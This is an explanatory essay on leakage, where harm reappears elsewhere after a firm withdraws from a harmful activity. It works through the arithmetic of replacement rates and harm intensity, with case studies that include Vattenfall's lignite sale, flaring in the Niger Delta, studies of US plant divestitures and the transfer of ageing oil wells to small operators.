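# When a responsible firm withdraws from a harmful activity and a less careful one takes it over

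## What leakage is and how to tell whether an exit helps

Companies sometimes close or sell a polluting plant, stop making a product, or turn away a class of customer because that business does harm. The harm may then end, or another company may carry on the same activity, sometimes with less care. Economists and climate negotiators call the harm that reappears elsewhere leakage. Whether leakage cancels or outweighs the good done by the exit depends on a few quantities that one can try to estimate.

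The Swedish state-owned energy company Vattenfall made an exit of this kind in 2016. On 18 April it agreed to sell its German business in lignite, a soft brown coal, to the Czech energy group EPH and its financial partner, PPF Investments. The deal covered three power stations, a half share in a fourth, the open-cast mines that supplied them and about 7,500 employees. Vattenfall's chief executive, Magnus Hall, said the company wanted to reduce its "CO2 exposure". The sale closed on 30 September, according to Vattenfall (2016), and the company later reported that its annual emissions had dropped from 83.8 to 23.7 million tonnes.

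The power stations kept running. According to Mining Report's *The German Lignite Industry in 2017* (2018), Germany produced 171.3 million tonnes of lignite in 2017, the first full year under the new owner, against 171.6 million the year before, and its carbon dioxide emissions from lignite fell by 1 million tonnes to 166 million. The sale removed some 60 million tonnes a year from Vattenfall's emissions accounts, while the national total for lignite barely changed. That total includes plants that Vattenfall never owned, but figures for individual stations also show continued emissions. Boxberg, one of the stations sold, emitted 19.5 million tonnes in its peak year, 2015, and still emitted 13.1 million in 2023, its lowest year in Energy-Charts' *Carbon dioxide (CO₂) emissions from Lignite-fired power plants in germany* (2025).

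Leakage is harm that appears elsewhere because one actor reduced or ended its own harmful activity. The United Nations climate convention (UNFCCC) standard *Addressing leakage in mechanism methodologies* (2025), which covers carbon credits under the Paris Agreement, also requires this causal link. It limits leakage to changes in emissions outside a project's boundary that are "attributable to the activity". UNFCCC's draft revision of July 2026 keeps that wording.

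Three further terms make leakage measurable:

- The leakage rate is the harm added elsewhere divided by the harm that the exiting actor removed. At 30% the exit keeps 70% of its apparent benefit; above 100% it makes things worse.
- The replacement rate is the share of the exiting firm's activity that others take over, in units of the activity itself, such as barrels or tonnes.
- Harm intensity is harm per unit of activity, for example emissions per barrel.

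Authors use "leakage" differently. *Estimating the Emissions Reductions from Supply-side Fossil Fuel Interventions* (Prest, Fell and colleagues, 2023) uses "market leakage" for the share of withdrawn barrels that other producers replace. This replacement rate equals the leakage rate only if the new barrels are exactly as dirty as the old ones.

### The routes by which harm moves

The most direct route is the sale of the asset itself, as in the German case. A divestiture is the sale of a plant, field or business unit that keeps operating under a new owner. Something similar can happen with a single machine. UNFCCC gives the example of a project that replaces a fossil-fuel boiler with one that burns biomass, after which somebody else installs the old boiler elsewhere. Under the standard, this is a source of leakage if the old equipment still works and has value for third parties.

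Harm can also move without any asset changing hands, when a rival supplier fills the gap. If a firm closes a mine, the price of the mineral rises a little, and other firms dig more because it has become more profitable. *Time to fix the biodiversity leak* (Balmford, Ball and colleagues, 2025) cites a well-studied example from forestry. The United States government protected old-growth forest in the Pacific Northwest, which cut annual timber harvests there by about 2.1 billion board-feet. In response, softwood harvests elsewhere in North America rose by 1.7 billion board-feet. That is a replacement rate of roughly 0.8, not counting any extra logging on other continents.

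Sometimes the customers or the production move. Balmford and colleagues call it "activity-shifting" leakage when people displaced by a nature reserve farm, log, hunt or fish somewhere else. In commerce, a customer refused by one supplier may take the order to another, and a manufacturer may move a factory to a country with laxer rules. Factory relocation is a persistent concern wherever one region prices carbon on its own.

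Leakage can also happen through knowledge. A firm that leaves a field may release skilled staff, sell its designs or have already published its methods. A power station has one operator at a time, but any number of successors can use the same method at once, so the replacement rate by this route can exceed 1. This route is also harder to close off, because nobody can remove a technique that other people have learned in the way that a carbon-credit scheme can require the owner of an old boiler to scrap it and show proof.

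### The break-even condition

Suppose that a firm gives up q units of an activity and that each unit did harm h1. The exit removes q·h1 of harm. If others take over a share r of those units, at harm intensity h2, they add q·r·h2. The net change in harm is therefore

q(r·h2 − h1),

and the exit backfires, in the sense that total harm rises, when r is greater than h1/h2. Dividing the harm added by the harm removed gives the leakage rate, r·h2/h1, so the same condition amounts to a leakage rate above 100%.

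If a firm gives up 100 units of an activity, each causing 1 unit of harm, and each replacement unit causes twice as much harm, the break-even replacement rate is 1/2, so the exit reduces total harm only if other firms replace fewer than 50 units.

| Replacement rate | Harm removed | Harm added elsewhere | Net change | Leakage rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 100 | 80 | −20 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100% |
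| 0.6 | 100 | 120 | +20 | 120% |

If the replacements do no more harm per unit than the original, h1/h2 is at least 1, and the exit cannot backfire unless others do more of the activity than the leaving firm gave up. Unless that happens, a case against an exit must show both that a competitor picked up the business and that the competitor does more harm per unit. If the competitor is much more harmful, even modest replacement is enough for the exit to backfire. At five times the harm per unit, for example, the threshold falls to 0.2, so the exit backfires if others replace more than a fifth of what the firm gave up.

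Balmford and colleagues compare two hypothetical programmes to show how much the result depends on intensity. Each programme returns 1,000 square kilometres of farmland to nature, and in both they assume that other producers make up all of the lost harvest, so r is 1. In Brazil the land grew soy, and the countries that would expand their soy exports are mostly less rich in species, so the local gain probably exceeds the loss abroad. In the United Kingdom the land grew wheat, barley and oilseed rape. British buyers would import the shortfall, very largely from countries with more biodiversity to lose, and the damage there would substantially exceed the gain at home.

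In announcing the work, the University of Cambridge said that taking typical British cropland out of use could do perhaps five times as much damage globally as it does good locally. The analysis is exploratory, and it makes the strong assumption that the lost production is fully replaced elsewhere (r = 1). But if the damage is five times the benefit at full replacement, the break-even rate is 0.2. Taking the land out of use would therefore do net harm even if much less of the production were replaced, provided the intensity figures are about right.

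### Where the replacement rate comes from

In an ordinary market the replacement rate depends on how strongly sellers and buyers react to price. Economists express this as an elasticity, the percentage change in quantity that follows a 1% change in price. When a firm withdraws a small quantity, the price rises until two responses together close the gap: other suppliers produce more, and buyers make do with less. The suppliers' part of that adjustment is the replacement rate:

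r = supply elasticity of the others / (that elasticity + absolute demand elasticity).

Suppose the supply elasticity is 0.6, the demand elasticity is −0.4, and the firm withdraws 1% of the market. The price rises by 1%, which leads other suppliers to add 0.6% of the market and buyers to give up 0.4%, so r = 0.6. If the replacements are twice as harmful, as in the table, they add 1.2 units of harm for each unit the exit removes, so the exit does damage even in this ordinary market.

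The formula gives r = 1 only if buyers do not react to price at all, or if other suppliers will provide any quantity at the existing price. Prest and colleagues consider both implausible for oil, so they reject the "perfect substitution" argument that a barrel left in the ground in one place is simply extracted somewhere else. They averaged 21 published estimates of demand elasticity (−0.33) and nine of supply elasticity (0.42), which gives a replacement rate of 56%. These are long-run elasticities. Short-run elasticities are a poor guide to how much of a gap others will eventually fill, because hardly anyone can adjust within a few months.

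They then added emissions intensities for 586 oil and gas fields. An average barrel causes about 520 kg of carbon dioxide equivalent from the well to the exhaust pipe, and withdrawing one saves about 220 kg after replacement. A barrel from the Canadian oil sands causes 650 kg, and withdrawing one saves about 350 kg if average oil takes its place. Emissions fell in nearly 99% of 1.53 million simulations with varying inputs.

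The exceptions fit the break-even condition. If oil-sands crude, at 650 kg a barrel, were the only replacement for light oil, at 500 kg, the break-even replacement rate would be 500/650, or about 77%. Prest and colleagues find that withdrawals backfire mainly when dirty oil replaces relatively clean oil at rates above 75%. They think such a swap is unlikely.

This reassuring result can't be assumed to hold in other industries. About three quarters of the emissions from a barrel of oil come from burning the finished fuel, whoever pumped the oil, so h2 is always close to h1. Where a careless operator does several times the harm of a careful one, a replacement rate of 56% would easily make an exit backfire. The formula also assumes that harm ends when buyers leave the market, although some of them will switch to a substitute that does harm of its own. For oil this correction is small so far,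 because drivers have had few alternatives, and an electric car on an average grid causes only about a quarter to a third of the emissions of a petrol car per mile.

This arithmetic doesn't apply when a firm sells a working asset. The sale removes no supply from the market, so it shouldn't raise the price or cause buyers to drop out. Because the new owner took on the plant to run it, the replacement rate starts close to 1. The effect on harm then depends on how harmfully the new owner operates and for how long. At equal yearly output, the sale increases the asset's total harm if the new owner's intensity multiplied by its years of operation exceeds the seller's intensity multiplied by the years it would have kept operating.

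Intensity can rise after a sale because the buyer spends less on upkeep, or because it has too few assets to pay for damage and so has less reason to prevent it. Vattenfall gave its buyer 15 billion Swedish kronor in cash along with 18 billion in liabilities and provisions, which included the duty to restore the mined land. The contract barred dividends for three years.

The sharper dispute over the German sale was about how long the mines and power plants would keep running. Annika Jacobsson of Greenpeace Nordic told DW, the German broadcaster, that the Swedish government had forbidden Vattenfall to open new coal mines and that its existing ones would run out by about 2030, while EPH was under no such limit. Öko-Institut (2020), a German environmental research institute, describes a business plan that it traces to the transfer of ownership. Under that plan, the older units at Boxberg would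 close at the end of 2028, but the two newest would close only at the end of 2040 and 2041. If Jacobsson was right about what would have happened under Vattenfall, the plan would keep those two units running roughly a decade longer.

Even then, the added harm would be smaller than the power station's own emissions, because a station that stays open displaces some output from others. The UNFCCC therefore asks for the intensity of whatever the transferred equipment replaces, as well as the equipment's own intensity, remaining lifetime and hours of use.

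### What evidence of leakage needs

Jacobsson's argument rests on a claim about a hypothetical case in which Vattenfall kept its mines until the coal ran out. Every estimate of leakage depends on a hypothetical of this kind. The Ivey Energy Centre writes in a report on fossil fuels left in the ground that measuring leakage requires "estimating a counterfactual state of the world". Researchers need to compare what followed the exit with what would have followed had the firm stayed, but only the first is on record. Prest and colleagues give the example of a well in New Mexico that produces one barrel less, which leads a producer elsewhere in the country or the world to produce half a barrel more. Nobody can directly observe that the extra half barrel is a response to the cut, so researchers have to model the market or find a comparable place where no exit occurred.

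Comparing emissions before and after an exit can mislead in either direction. Emissions from German lignite fell by around 5 million tonnes in 2018, the second full year after Vattenfall's sale. Mining Report attributes the fall largely to the transfer of generating units, including one at Jänschwalde, into an emergency reserve, so the new owner can't be credited with all of it. Likewise, a rise after an exit may be due to growing demand or a new law.

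Balmford and colleagues cite a study of 423 protected areas in East Africa, which found that forest loss in the surrounding belts was often above the regional average, particularly around national parks that had slowed clearing inside their borders. Displaced farming and logging would produce this pattern, but they warn that it is difficult to attribute the cause in such cases.

The harm an exit removes also depends on the baseline. Prest and colleagues note that retiring an oil field removes no harm if the field was going to close anyway for lack of profit. If an owner sells a plant that it would otherwise have shut, the sale removes hardly any harm and may add years of it.

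Showing that an exit failed to reduce harm therefore takes different evidence from showing that it increased harm. An exit failed to reduce harm if the leakage rate was about 100%, because others took over the activity and did about as much damage with it. An exit increased harm if the rate was above 100%, which requires evidence that the successors were more harmful per unit, operated for longer or did more of the activity. An exit may also have helped less than it seemed to, as the oil estimates imply. Whether a firm may stay on the ground that someone else would do the same is a separate, ethical question.

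The 2017 figures for the German sale are good evidence that Vattenfall's exit did not reduce harm, at least in the near term. Whether it increased harm depends on how long Vattenfall would have kept the plants open and how long the new owner does.

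## Polluting plants and oil fields sold to less scrutinised owners

Vattenfall's sale of its German lignite business left emissions roughly unchanged, at least at first, but emissions appear to have risen after the sale of the Umuechem oil field in the Niger Delta. Shell, TotalEnergies and Eni sold the field in January 2021 to Trans-Niger Oil & Gas, a Nigerian company backed by private equity funds, which buy companies, run them for some years and then sell them. Oil wells also produce gas, and operators that don't use or sell it often burn it on site, which is called flaring. Flaring releases carbon dioxide and some methane, which has more than 80 times the warming power of carbon dioxide over its first 20 years in the air.

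In *Transferred Emissions*, a report for the American campaign group Environmental Defense Fund, Malek, Baxter and colleagues (2022) tracked flaring at the Umuechem field using satellite infrared instruments, which detect the heat of flares at night. The instruments detected almost no routine flaring from 2013 until the sale. Afterwards, flaring was around 4.1 million cubic feet of gas a week.

Andrew Baxter told Gizmodo that average flaring "almost immediately quadrupled", while Quartz's *Oil companies are selling assets in a way that harms the climate* puts the increase at nearly nine-fold. If both mean a rise to 4.1 million cubic feet, the earlier average was either about 1 million or a little under half a million. These multiples vary because the starting figure was so small, so the absolute amount is a better guide.

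The timing makes it likely that the change of operator contributed to the rise in flaring. According to The Financial Express' *Oil giants sell dirty wells to buyers with looser climate goals*, Trans-Niger said it intended to triple the field's production, and more oil usually brings up more gas. But there had been almost no flaring before, and tripling it would still leave very little, so extra output would explain the jump only if it brought up more gas than the existing equipment could handle. The satellite data cannot show what Shell and its partners would have done had they stayed. A compressor or pipeline might have failed in early 2021 whoever held the licence, and we cannot rule that out from one field.

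Evidence from neighbouring fields makes a local accident less likely. Climate Home News' *Gas flaring soars in Niger Delta post-Shell, afflicting communities* (2026) used satellite data from the monitoring group SkyTruth to report on two other fields in OML 17, the licence block that changed hands in 2021. At Agbada, flaring doubled immediately after the sale, almost doubled again the following year and has stayed close to that level. At Nkali, it was nearly four times higher in the year after the sale. The three fields share a buyer, a sale date and probably some pipelines, so they aren't independent tests. Neighbouring flares are also hard to tell apart when each satellite pixel covers 750 by 750 metres. *VIIRS Nightfire Super-Resolution Method for Multiyear Cataloging of Natural Gas Flaring Sites* (Zhizhin, Elvidge and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for separating them, which should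 make such comparisons more reliable.

### Who sells oil and gas fields to whom

Malek and colleagues analysed 2,995 oil and gas deals from 2017 to 2021, including the Umuechem deal. In 886 of them, a company listed on a stock exchange sold to a private one, and in 541, a private company sold to a listed one. Private companies generally have to disclose less about their emissions.

Malek and colleagues also checked each buyer and seller for four kinds of commitment: a net-zero pledge, a methane target, a promise to end routine flaring, and membership of the Oil and Gas Methane Partnership, whose members agree to measure their methane directly. Deals in which the seller had a commitment that the buyer lacked rose from about 10% of all deals in 2018 to 15% in 2021, and from 15% to 30% by value. Most deals were between companies with no commitments.

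A pledge is only indirect evidence of how a company runs a field. Eni pointed out to E&P for *Oil and Gas M&A Threaten Emission Reduction Efforts* that it had not been the operator at Umuechem, so its own targets may have had little to do with how the field was run. Malek and colleagues also applied the commitments that companies held in early 2022 to every deal since 2017. A company that sold its worst fields in 2017 and announced a net-zero target in 2021 would therefore count as a committed seller, even if the sale had made the target easy to announce. They defend the method by arguing that a company's current targets cover the fields it bought earlier, but they concede that it could mislead where commitments have changed a lot. The method does have the advantage that the rise from 10% to 15% can't simply reflect more companies making pledges over time, because each company keeps the same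 label throughout.

Malek and colleagues examined what happened after three sales. They chose these from deals they had already classed as risky, partly based on where good data existed, and they write that the cases are not representative. One is the Umuechem sale. In another, Apache sold some 2,100 wells in West Texas to a buyer that was slow to plug idle wells.

The figures for the remaining case don't support its heading, "Asset transfer results in significantly higher flaring". In March 2021 Oasis Petroleum sold its wells in the Delaware Basin, an oil region in Texas, to Percussion Petroleum II. In the six months before the sale, the wells had a flaring intensity of 11.7%, compared with 4.0% for a group of similar producers and 1.5% for the whole basin. In the six months afterwards, the basin average fell by 38%, to 0.93%, while flaring intensity hardly changed at the sold wells or among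 the similar producers. The wells missed the basin's improvement under their new owner, but the sale made no difference relative to similar producers.

The Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, claimed more in its publicity than the research supports. Its press release, *As Oil Majors Take on Climate Goals*, refers to "dramatic emissions increases" after the sales. But Malek and colleagues write that the trends do not guarantee that deals are raising emissions, and that their cases show only that some sales can raise them.

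### What happened at American factories after 888 sales

The conclusion about the Delaware Basin wells depends on the comparison group, and three cases are unlikely to settle which group is right. In *Sustainability or Greenwashing*, Duchin, Gao and Xu (2025) studied a much larger sample of 888 divestitures of American industrial plants between 2000 and 2020. These covered 1,105 plants, most of them in heavily polluting manufacturing industries such as chemicals and fabricated metals. American plants in certain industries must report their releases of more than 600 toxic chemicals and chemical groups to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) if they have at least ten employees and exceed a threshold quantity. The researchers could therefore track each chemical at each plant before and after the plant changed hands.

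Their method is called difference-in-differences. Suppose that a plant released 100 tonnes of a solvent a year before its sale and 90 tonnes afterwards, and that comparable plants which nobody sold went from 200 to 180 tonnes over the same years. Both fell by 10%, so none of the fall at the sold plant is due to the sale. In its basic form, the regression that makes this comparison across the whole sample is

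Y(i,t) = β·Divested(i)·Post(i,t) + α(i) + τ(t) + ε(i,t).

Here Y is the amount of one chemical released by one plant in year t. The term α allows for some plants always releasing more than others, τ accounts for anything that affects releases of that chemical at all plants in a given year, such as a new rule, and ε is the unexplained remainder. Divested·Post equals 1 for a sold plant after its sale and 0 otherwise, so β is the change in releases associated with the new owner. The method assumes that sold and unsold plants would have followed the same trend without the sales. To make this more plausible, Duchin and colleagues also ran versions that compare each sold plant only with never-sold plants in the same industry and state.

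β was statistically indistinguishable from zero in every version of their main results. The results were much the same when they measured pollution per unit of production, weighted chemicals by toxicity, or added the private equity buyers that they left out of their main sample. The plants' efforts to recycle and treat waste did not change either. In terms of the break-even condition, the replacement rate was close to 1 and the buyers' harm intensity was about equal to the sellers', so the leakage rate was about 100%.

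This is evidence that the sales did not reduce pollution, but it doesn't show that they increased it. Duchin and colleagues calculate that they could have detected a change of 2–3% of a standard deviation, but a few enormous releases inflate that standard deviation. The average release in their data is 16,893 pounds a year, while the median is 483, so a change that would matter at an ordinary plant might be too small to detect. The average effect could also be zero because some buyers cleaned up while others polluted more.

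It is harder to know what the sellers would have done with the plants if they had kept them. Other firms' unsold plants may be a poor guide, because many sellers were under unusual pressure. After an environmental incident, such as a fine or public criticism over pollution, the chance that a company sold a polluting plant in the same year or the next nearly doubled, rising by 1.3 percentage points. Social and governance incidents had no such effect, and environmental incidents did not make companies more likely to sell assets that don't pollute. If companies under that pressure would otherwise have cleaned up their plants, selling did harm that a comparison with unsold plants does not show.

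Duchin and colleagues have some evidence against that possibility. Releases did not fall at the plants the sellers kept, so these companies do not seem to have been cleaning up in general. But the sale itself may have relieved the pressure to clean up.

The buyers were under less scrutiny than the sellers on four measures, though the gaps were not large. They were 7.9 percentage points more likely to be private companies and 5.1 points more likely to have no rating for environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance. They were also more likely to be headquartered in a Republican-leaning county and to have had no recent environmental incident.

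Many buyers already did business with the seller. Firms with a supply relationship or joint venture with the seller were 34% more likely to be the buyer than matched firms without one, and buyers and sellers often formed new ties of this kind after the sale. Qiping Xu told Moist (2025), in *The Pollution Shell Game*, that "You find a friend you already have an existing business relationship with", and buy the plant's output from that friend. Climate Home News reports that Shell, too, still trades oil from Nigerian terminals that it handed over when it later left onshore production there.

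The sellers gained a good deal from these deals:

- Their environmental ratings rose by 27% of a standard deviation, and they became about 12 percentage points more likely to mention environmental improvements in conference calls with investors.
- Their chance of facing an EPA enforcement action fell by 4 to 8 percentage points, from an average of 7.4%.
- Their shares did better on the announcement when the plant was dirtier. The abnormal return was 3 to 4 percentage points higher for plants in the most polluting quarter of sales than for those in the least polluting.

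Enforcement fell partly because the EPA has less reason to pursue a company over a plant it no longer runs. The rise in ratings is more troubling, because rating agencies gave companies credit for an improvement that had not taken place. Xu has also warned of a market with a green part and "a sector that keeps getting dirtier". The sector can get dirtier by acquiring more of the dirty plants, even if no individual plant does.

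Berg, Ma and Streitz (2024) studied companies worldwide in *Out of sight, out of mind* and found that large, mainly European firms under pressure from investors sold polluting assets to less conspicuous ones. They estimate that these sales transferred 369 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent to new owners after the 2015 Paris Agreement. In a 2023 version of the paper, Berg and colleagues report that large emitters cut their emissions by around 11–15% relative to less prominent listed companies, mostly by selling assets, and did not step up other efforts to reduce emissions. Vattenfall's reported emissions fell in the same way after its lignite sale.

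The 369 million tonnes of emissions moved from one company's accounts to another's, so the figure does not measure added harm. Finding out whether emissions rose under the new owners requires tracking the facilities themselves, which *Impacts of ownership changes on emissions and industrial production* does for Europe. Facilities that kept operating after a change of owner had about the same emissions and emissions intensity as before. Emissions fell sharply only where the acquired firm shut down, and other producers may then have taken up some of the output.

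### When a new owner might be cleaner

Private companies do not always pollute more than listed ones. In *Corporate governance and pollution externalities of public and private firms*, Shive and Forster (2019) compared the greenhouse gas emissions of American companies from 2007 to 2016. Private firms without a private equity backer emitted about a third of a standard deviation less than comparable listed firms and were less likely to incur EPA penalties. Firms with a private equity backer did not differ much from listed ones. One possible explanation, which they take from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, is that an owner who helps run a company may feel more responsible for what it does than a shareholder with one vote among thousands.

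This result is a weak guide to what happens when a listed company sells a plant. Shive and Forster compared different firms and did not follow plants from one owner to the next. Independent private firms made up only 5.4% of their full sample, and their database favours larger ones and those that issue publicly traded debt. The sample also includes customer-owned electricity cooperatives and a company owned largely by farmers. Owners who live near a plant have their own reasons to keep it clean, and they are not obviously the people who would buy an unwanted chemical works. Among listed companies, emissions were lower where mutual funds held more of the shares, which fits the more common view that outside scrutiny restrains pollution.

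In *Does Private Equity Ownership Make Firms Cleaner?*, Bellon (2022) examined the chemicals used in 166,279 American oil and gas wells fracked between 2010 and 2021. Operators frack a well by injecting water and chemicals at high pressure to crack the rock. Private equity ownership reduced the use of toxic chemicals by 24.8% in states with an above-median risk of environmental enforcement. The reduction was 52.2% in states where most voters supported the Democrats, whose state governments tend to regulate pollution more strictly.

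The effect reversed where owners faced less risk of regulation. In 2015 the federal government issued a rule that would have restricted fracking on federal land and Native American reservations. A court blocked the rule in 2016 and the Trump administration withdrew it in 2017, so new restrictions there were unlikely until a legal challenge in 2018. During that period, private equity-backed companies used about 40% more toxic chemicals at wells in those areas, relative to their wells elsewhere.

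Bellon's explanation is that private equity owners pursue profit more single-mindedly than other owners and control managers more tightly. These owners spend money to prevent pollution when it is likely to lead to a fine, a lawsuit or a costly new rule, but not otherwise. Managers of a listed company may prefer to put off paying for cleaner methods and leave the legal bill to their successors, while a small private firm may be unable to raise the money for cleaner equipment. Control seems to matter too, since Bellon found no reduction in toxic chemicals where a private equity fund financed wells without gaining control of the management.

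Bellon's claims have narrowed over time. An earlier draft (Bellon, 2021) reported that private equity ownership on average cut the use of toxic chemicals by 70% and a satellite-based measure of carbon dioxide emissions by 50%. By 2022 the main result was that the effect depended on liability. The published version of *Does Private Equity Ownership Make Firms Cleaner?* limits the finding to buyouts of companies that were already private. It therefore doesn't cover a sale like the one at Umuechem, where listed companies sold to a private equity-backed one. The chemicals in fracking fluid are also a different problem from flaring.

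Still, liability could plausibly explain why the findings for American factories and Nigerian oil fields differ. American pollution limits apply to a factory whoever owns it, and a buyer that lets releases rise risks the same penalties as the seller did. If operators in the Niger Delta face less risk of penalties for flaring, the amount they flare depends more on their own standards, which change when a field is sold. Nobody has tested this explanation across countries, but two comparisons within the United States are consistent with it.

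The Permian Basin, the country's largest oil region, straddles Texas and New Mexico, and New Mexico has stricter rules on venting and flaring. S&P Global estimates that methane emissions relative to output in 2025 were 0.39% on the Texas side and 0.25% in New Mexico. Based on satellite observations from 2024 and 2025, the Environmental Defense Fund reports that New Mexico operators released less than half as much methane relative to production as Texas operators. S&P Global cautions that differences in pipelines and field maturity may explain part of the gap.

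A 1996 law reduced American lenders' exposure to the cost of cleaning up polluted property that borrowers had pledged as collateral. Bellon's *Fresh Start or Fresh Water* found that this weaker liability led the affected borrowers to pollute more and cut their investment in pollution control by 14.7%, even though no sale took place.

How much a new owner can change emissions also depends on the pollutant. Methane leaks, unlike the carbon dioxide from burning the finished fuel, depend heavily on how well the operator maintains its equipment. According to Cuadros, a reporter at ProPublica, barely productive "stripper" wells supply 6% of American oil and gas, yet recent studies attribute roughly half of the sector's methane emissions to them, partly because many are run-down and poorly monitored. A buyer that spends less on maintaining such wells could raise emissions considerably even if it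 pumps no more oil than the seller did, and a buyer that repairs them could cut emissions a lot.

The threat of liability restrains only owners with enough money to pay. A lack of money was probably not the main problem at the American factories, where Duchin and colleagues found that buyers were, on average, less likely than sellers to default on their debts.

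## Ageing wells sold to companies that cannot pay for cleanup

When an oil or gas well reaches the end of its life, its operator has to plug it. A crew removes the old equipment and sets plugs at different depths to seal off the rock layers that hold oil and gas. An unplugged well can leak methane and the carcinogen benzene, and can contaminate soil and groundwater. Plugging typically costs between $20,000 and $180,000 a well, according to *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026), a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research. The operator has to pay after the well has stopped earning, so the money has to come from elsewhere.

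A well becomes an "orphan" when its operator goes out of business or disappears. Usually, a state or the federal government then has to pay to plug it, or nobody does it. In an interview with Resources for the Future, an American research institute, the economist Sarah Armitage said that states have documented around 120,000 orphaned wells and may have another 300,000 to 800,000 to document. Not all of them result from sales, since some date from the 1860s, before anyone kept records. The public bill is growing. *Liability for Texas orphan wells soars* (Cowan, 2026) reports that by March 2026 Texas had approved 3,632 orphan wells for plugging at state expense, at an estimated cost of $202 million. The cost per well had risen from $23,807 in 2016 to $55,629.

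### Why a well with negative value can find a buyer

Economists call a firm judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay for the damage it may cause. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed how such a firm behaves. If it has $30,000, it treats a liability of $100,000 exactly as it would treat one of $30,000, because it cannot lose more than it has. Let x be the cost of the care a firm takes, p(x) the probability of an accident at that level of care, and L the harm an accident does. The best level of care for society minimises

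x + p(x)·L.

A firm that is liable for all the harm it causes, but has assets of only y, minimises

x + p(x)·y

if it is indifferent to risk. Suppose that a precaution costs $5,000 and makes a $100,000 accident ten percentage points less likely. It prevents $10,000 of expected harm but saves a firm with $30,000 only $3,000, so the firm doesn't take it. Firms with very few assets take no care at all. They also have too much incentive to enter a dangerous business in the first place.

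Shavell's model is about accidents, which may never happen, whereas a well's owner knows years ahead that it will have to be plugged. A solvent owner therefore has time to sell the well to a buyer who will be unable to pay for the plugging.

A well might earn another $50,000 after operating costs and then cost $100,000 to plug. It is worth −$50,000 to an owner that will pay the plugging bill, but +$50,000 to a buyer with no other assets, which can collect the earnings and then go bankrupt. Any price between those two figures leaves both companies better off, so the seller could even pay the buyer to take the well. If the seller gives it away, each company is $50,000 better off. Their combined gain of $100,000 equals the plugging bill that neither will pay. A buyer with other wells or cash to lose would gain less, because it might have to pay part of the bill.

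The buyer may not plan to go bankrupt, and may hope that oil prices will rise far enough to pay for the plugging. If prices don't rise enough, somebody else bears the loss. This can happen without a formal bankruptcy. Armitage notes that some operators stop filing reports, and the state loses track of them.

Governments try to prevent this by requiring financial assurance, a bond, deposit or guarantee that pays for cleanup if the operator does not. The operator can deposit its own cash or pay a surety company to guarantee the cleanup money. If the operator fails to clean up, it forfeits the deposit or owes the surety. The table shows how a cash bond changes the sale in the example.

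| Bond the buyer must post | Value to a solvent owner | Value to a buyer that will walk away | Joint gain from a sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −$50,000 | +$50,000 | $100,000 |
| $10,000 | −$50,000 | +$40,000 | $90,000 |
| $50,000 | −$50,000 | $0 | $50,000 |
| $100,000 | −$50,000 | −$50,000 | $0 |

A full bond removes the gain from escaping the cleanup bill but still allows sales that make sense for other reasons. If a small operator with lower costs could earn $70,000 from the same well, the well would be worth −$30,000 to it even with a full bond, compared with −$50,000 to the seller. The seller could then pay the buyer $40,000 to take the well. Each would be $10,000 better off, and the bond would still cover the cost of plugging.

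When an operator abandons a well, the public's loss depends on whether the state plugs it. If it does, taxpayers pay the full bill. If not, the public bears the damage from the open well, which may be more or less than the cost of plugging. *Costs and Benefits of Decommissioning Orphaned Oil and Gas Wells* (2026) covers about 2,150 sites in six states that a federal programme cleaned up. The work cost about $145 million, while the estimated benefits from lower methane emissions and higher property values ranged from $30 million to $170 million. The data were limited and the results sensitive to assumptions, but they suggest that some wells leak so little that plugging them costs more than it is worth, while others leak so much that plugging them would easily pay for itself.

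### What happened to wells that changed hands

The example shows that companies have a motive to pass on their cleanup bills, but not how often they do so. To measure this, Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman assembled records for *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (2026) on hundreds of thousands of wells in California, Colorado, Pennsylvania and Texas from 1992 to 2023. These states account for about 45% of American oil and gas production. The researchers chose them because they could obtain each well's full history of operators, whereas commercial databases often list only the latest one.

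About 10% of wells changed operator in a typical year. Excluding reorganisations within one company and large corporate mergers, the figure was 8%, or one transfer every 13 years for the average well. Ford School of Public Policy's *Large, profitable oil and gas companies pass environmental risks* (2026) puts this at roughly 20,000 to 30,000 transfers a year in the four states.

Wells with less expected future revenue changed hands more often. The researchers estimated each well's future revenue from its production history and from oil and gas prices. A well at the 25th percentile of estimated revenue was about 2 percentage points more likely to change hands in a given year than one at the 75th. Wells in the top quarter by value tended to go to companies larger than the seller. The rest tended to go to smaller companies, which people in the industry call moving "down the food chain".

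Armitage and colleagues then studied wells sold after the age of 15. Five years after a sale, operators were 5 percentage points less likely to have plugged a non-producing well than if it had not been sold, and the gap lasted for up to ten years. The comparison adjusts for age, depth, location, past production and other factors that affect a well's income or plugging cost.

The gap was wider when the buyer was small. NBER's baseline was idle wells that a large firm had kept. Compared with those, wells that a small firm had kept were about 4 percentage points less likely to have been plugged. The gap was about 9 points for wells that a large firm had sold to a small one, and about 13 for wells that one small firm had sold to another. The size of the operator therefore accounts for only part of the difference. Small firms that buy old wells may be financially weaker than other small firms,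 or the wells they buy may be worse in ways the researchers could not measure.

Two explanations fit the transfer of old wells to small companies. Industry groups say that small operators have lower overheads and specialise in wells that large companies can't run profitably. Environmental groups say that large companies are getting rid of cleanup bills. Production data partly support the industry's explanation, since wells that went to small firms were more likely to be still producing years later. But those wells produced less, and transferred wells as a group produced about as much as wells that weren't transferred. Armitage says the results rule out large increases in production, but not cost savings.

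Lower operating costs are a good reason to keep a well running, but they don't explain why a company would leave a non-producing well unplugged. The 5-point gap is for non-producing wells, so buyers keeping wells in use for longer can't be the whole explanation. A buyer might leave an idle well unplugged in case prices rise enough to restart it. Escape from liability still seems the better explanation for the plugging gap, while lower costs probably explain some of the sales. Both can motivate the same deal.

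The researchers do not claim to have proved that transfers cause the gap. Companies choose which wells to sell, and they may sell those they expect to be troublesome. To reduce this problem, the researchers looked separately at wells sold soon after a large corporate merger, when the new owner may be reorganizing its holdings, and at sales linked to price swings. They found less plugging after a transfer in all these analyses. If transfers do cause the gap, these sales increased harm, because other companies took over nearly all of the activity and each well became somewhat more likely to keep leaking after it stopped producing.

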